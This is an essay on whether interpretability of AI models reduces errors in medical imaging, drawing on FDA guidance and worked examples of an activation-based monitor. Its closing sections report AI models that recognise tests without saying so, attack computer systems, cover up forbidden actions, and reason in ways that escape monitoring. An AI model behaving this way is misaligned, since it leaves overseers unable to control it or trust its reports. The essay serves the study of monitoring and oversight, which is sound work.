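An explanation can be accurate and still miss important failures. If a scanner never recorded a detail, examining the reconstruction network cannot show whether the patient has it. An explanation can also cover one way a failure happens and miss the others, as the failed attempts to delete memorised images showed.

Rare cases are a particular problem because researchers usually develop and check explanations on common ones. The FDA warns of a similar problem in performance tests, where good average results can hide poor results for a subgroup. Suppose a system is right for 98 per cent of 950 ordinary scans and 60 per cent of 50 scans of patients with metal implants. Its overall accuracy is (931 + 30)/1,000, or 96.1 per cent, even though it is wrong on two in five scans with implants. If researchers name the network's features from a random sample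 of 20 scans, they should expect only one with an implant. They therefore need to test the explanation, as well as the model, separately on each subgroup.

The FDA also sees AI models as especially prone to unexpected differences of this kind. If patients with a disease mostly come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise that hospital's scans instead of the disease. Testing at a good spread of sites can expose this without an explanation of the network. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

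A partial explanation can do harm if people take it for a complete one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A developer who has explained the ten most active features in a network may feel less need to test it on implants. A method that doesn't look inside the network may cover more failures. For example, Kc and colleagues' method finds hallucinations by comparing a reconstruction with a full scan.

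### Someone who can act

An explanation reduces errors only if it changes what somebody does. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights part of a chest X-ray to explain a classifier's diagnosis of pneumonia. The heatmap shows the doctor which area influenced the diagnosis, but not which feature of that area mattered. It may have been a cloudy patch in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture with no medical meaning. Doctors have to guess, and they are likely to assume that the classifier used the sign they would have used themselves.

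A useful explanation helps its reader decide what to do. A radiologist who is told "this part of the image is a guess" could order a longer scan, but "feature 3,112 is active" would give them no reason to. A developer has more options, such as collecting more training data, restricting the product to certain patients or delaying its release. A passenger in a car travelling at 20 metres per second has almost no options, because the car covers 40 metres in the two seconds it takes to read a warning.

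The FDA recommends testing whether people actually receive, understand and correctly apply the information a device gives them. It also describes the doctor and the device as a team whose joint performance may matter more than the model's alone. By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes doctors trust incorrect images as much as correct ones, even when it describes the network perfectly.

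### Fewer errors than testing alone

Suppose a monitor reads a network's activations and flags images that are likely to be wrong. Of 10,000 images, 100 are wrong. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the wrong images and falsely flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 90 wrong images and 495 correct ones (5 per cent of 9,900), so about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged images are wrong.

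In general, the share of flagged images that are wrong is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a)

where p is the share of all images that are wrong, s is the share of wrong images that the monitor catches, and a is its false-alarm rate. The same monitor looks very different when errors are more or less common:

| Wrong images in 10,000 | Wrong images flagged | Correct images flagged | Share of flagged images that are wrong |
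|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

As the image model improves, a larger share of the monitor's warnings are false. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with 49 of every 50 flagged images may stop looking carefully. The monitor in the middle row is still useful, because the 585 images it flags include 90 wrong ones, while 585 images chosen at random would include about six on average.

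Reviewers may not correct every wrong image they see. Suppose they recognise and correct 60 per cent of the 90 wrong images, or 54, and spoil 2 per cent of the 495 correct ones, or about 10. The number of wrong images then falls from 100 to about 56, made up of 10 that the monitor missed, 36 that the reviewers missed and about 10 that they introduced.

The fourth premise requires a comparison with a simpler check. Suppose a check that compares each image with the scanner's measurements catches 85 wrong images at the same false-alarm rate. With the same reviewers, 59 wrong images remain, so reading the activations prevents only three more errors in 10,000 than the simpler check does. Using both could prevent more errors if they catch different ones, but it would also raise more false alarms. These figures are invented, because nobody has run this comparison on medical images. *Understanding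 AI from the Inside* also counts opportunity cost among the risks of interpretability, and in this example the developer might have prevented more errors by spending the money for the monitor on a wider test.

A monitor can also make a system look safer than it is. If the hospital withholds all 585 flagged images, only 10 of the remaining 9,415 are wrong, and the error rate appears to fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the hospital has not corrected any of the flagged images, and 585 patients have no result.

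The FDA illustrates this problem with two imaginary devices that detect skin disease in phone pictures. Both use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more pictures as low-quality. That device appears more accurate, possibly because the pictures it rejects are the difficult ones. The agency recommends reporting how many cases a device rejects and recalculating its performance as if the model had failed on all of them. In the monitor example, this worst case gives 595 failures in 10,000, or about 6 per cent. The true figure depends on what happens to the withheld images, so a developer should report both numbers.

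### Where an explanation can still help

Supporters of interpretability can reply that these objections apply mainly to explanations meant to prove a system safe or to guide decisions about individual patients. Developers can also use explanations in ways that don't require all four premises to hold fully.

One such use is to find shortcuts. An explanation might suggest that a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the drainage tube used to treat it, or that a world model estimates grip from the colour of the road. The developer can then test the suggestion directly, with untreated patients or dark dry roads. If the explanation is wrong, the test will show it, and the developer will have lost only a little time. Oh and Jin allow for this kind of use, since they think an explanation can supply a candidate hypothesis about the world if outside evidence supports it or there is a way to test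 it.

Explanations can also help developers test where failures are likely. Suppose a fault affects 0.1 per cent of all scans but 5 per cent of scans with metal implants, and the developer can check only 200 scans. A random sample would contain 0.2 faulty scans on average, so the developer would probably find none. If the developer suspects from the network's activations that implants are a problem and checks 200 scans with implants, about 10 would be faulty. The developer would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the targeted sample would overestimate it. A radiologist might also have suggested implants without looking at the network, so tests guided by explanations should be compared with tests guided by an expert's list of difficult cases.

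American rules come closest to requiring an explanation after something has gone wrong, when it can help to find the cause. The quality regulations that the FDA cites obliged manufacturers to identify the existing and potential causes of products that don't meet their requirements. Since February 2026 the agency has relied on ISO 13485, an international standard it considers substantially similar. The cause might be a change of scanner settings or a mislabelled batch of training images, which investigators could find without interpretability. If they rule these out, they may have to look at what the network computed.

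The best evidence that interpretability helps with investigations comes from language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally classified its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines, and they could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Unlike most studies of interpretability, this benchmark compares investigators with and without an explanation. But the researchers had planted the fault, and natural ones may be harder to find.

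Continuous monitoring is the most ambitious of these uses, because a monitor has to work on every image, not just help an expert with a few. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in patients, input data and performance after a device goes on sale. It generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices it clears as equivalent to an existing one, but it may require one for new types of device or as a condition of approval. Most of the monitoring it describes tracks data and results, though a model's activations might also help reveal unfamiliar scans.

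### A change of direction in language-model research

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards these practical uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that his team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. He writes that over the previous year the team had given more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

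One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI companies need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its output may not reveal.

The other main reason is monitoring. Companies often check a language model by reading its answers and its written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these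 tools reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

The update shows that experienced researchers consider interpretability useful for safety work, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors. Their reasons apply only partly to image models. A language model that behaves well while it is being watched can have a problem that doesn't show in its output. When an image model adds a blood vessel that doesn't exist, the error is in the picture, but nobody has the correct picture to compare it with. Reading the activations would help only if they differ when the network produces unsupported detail.
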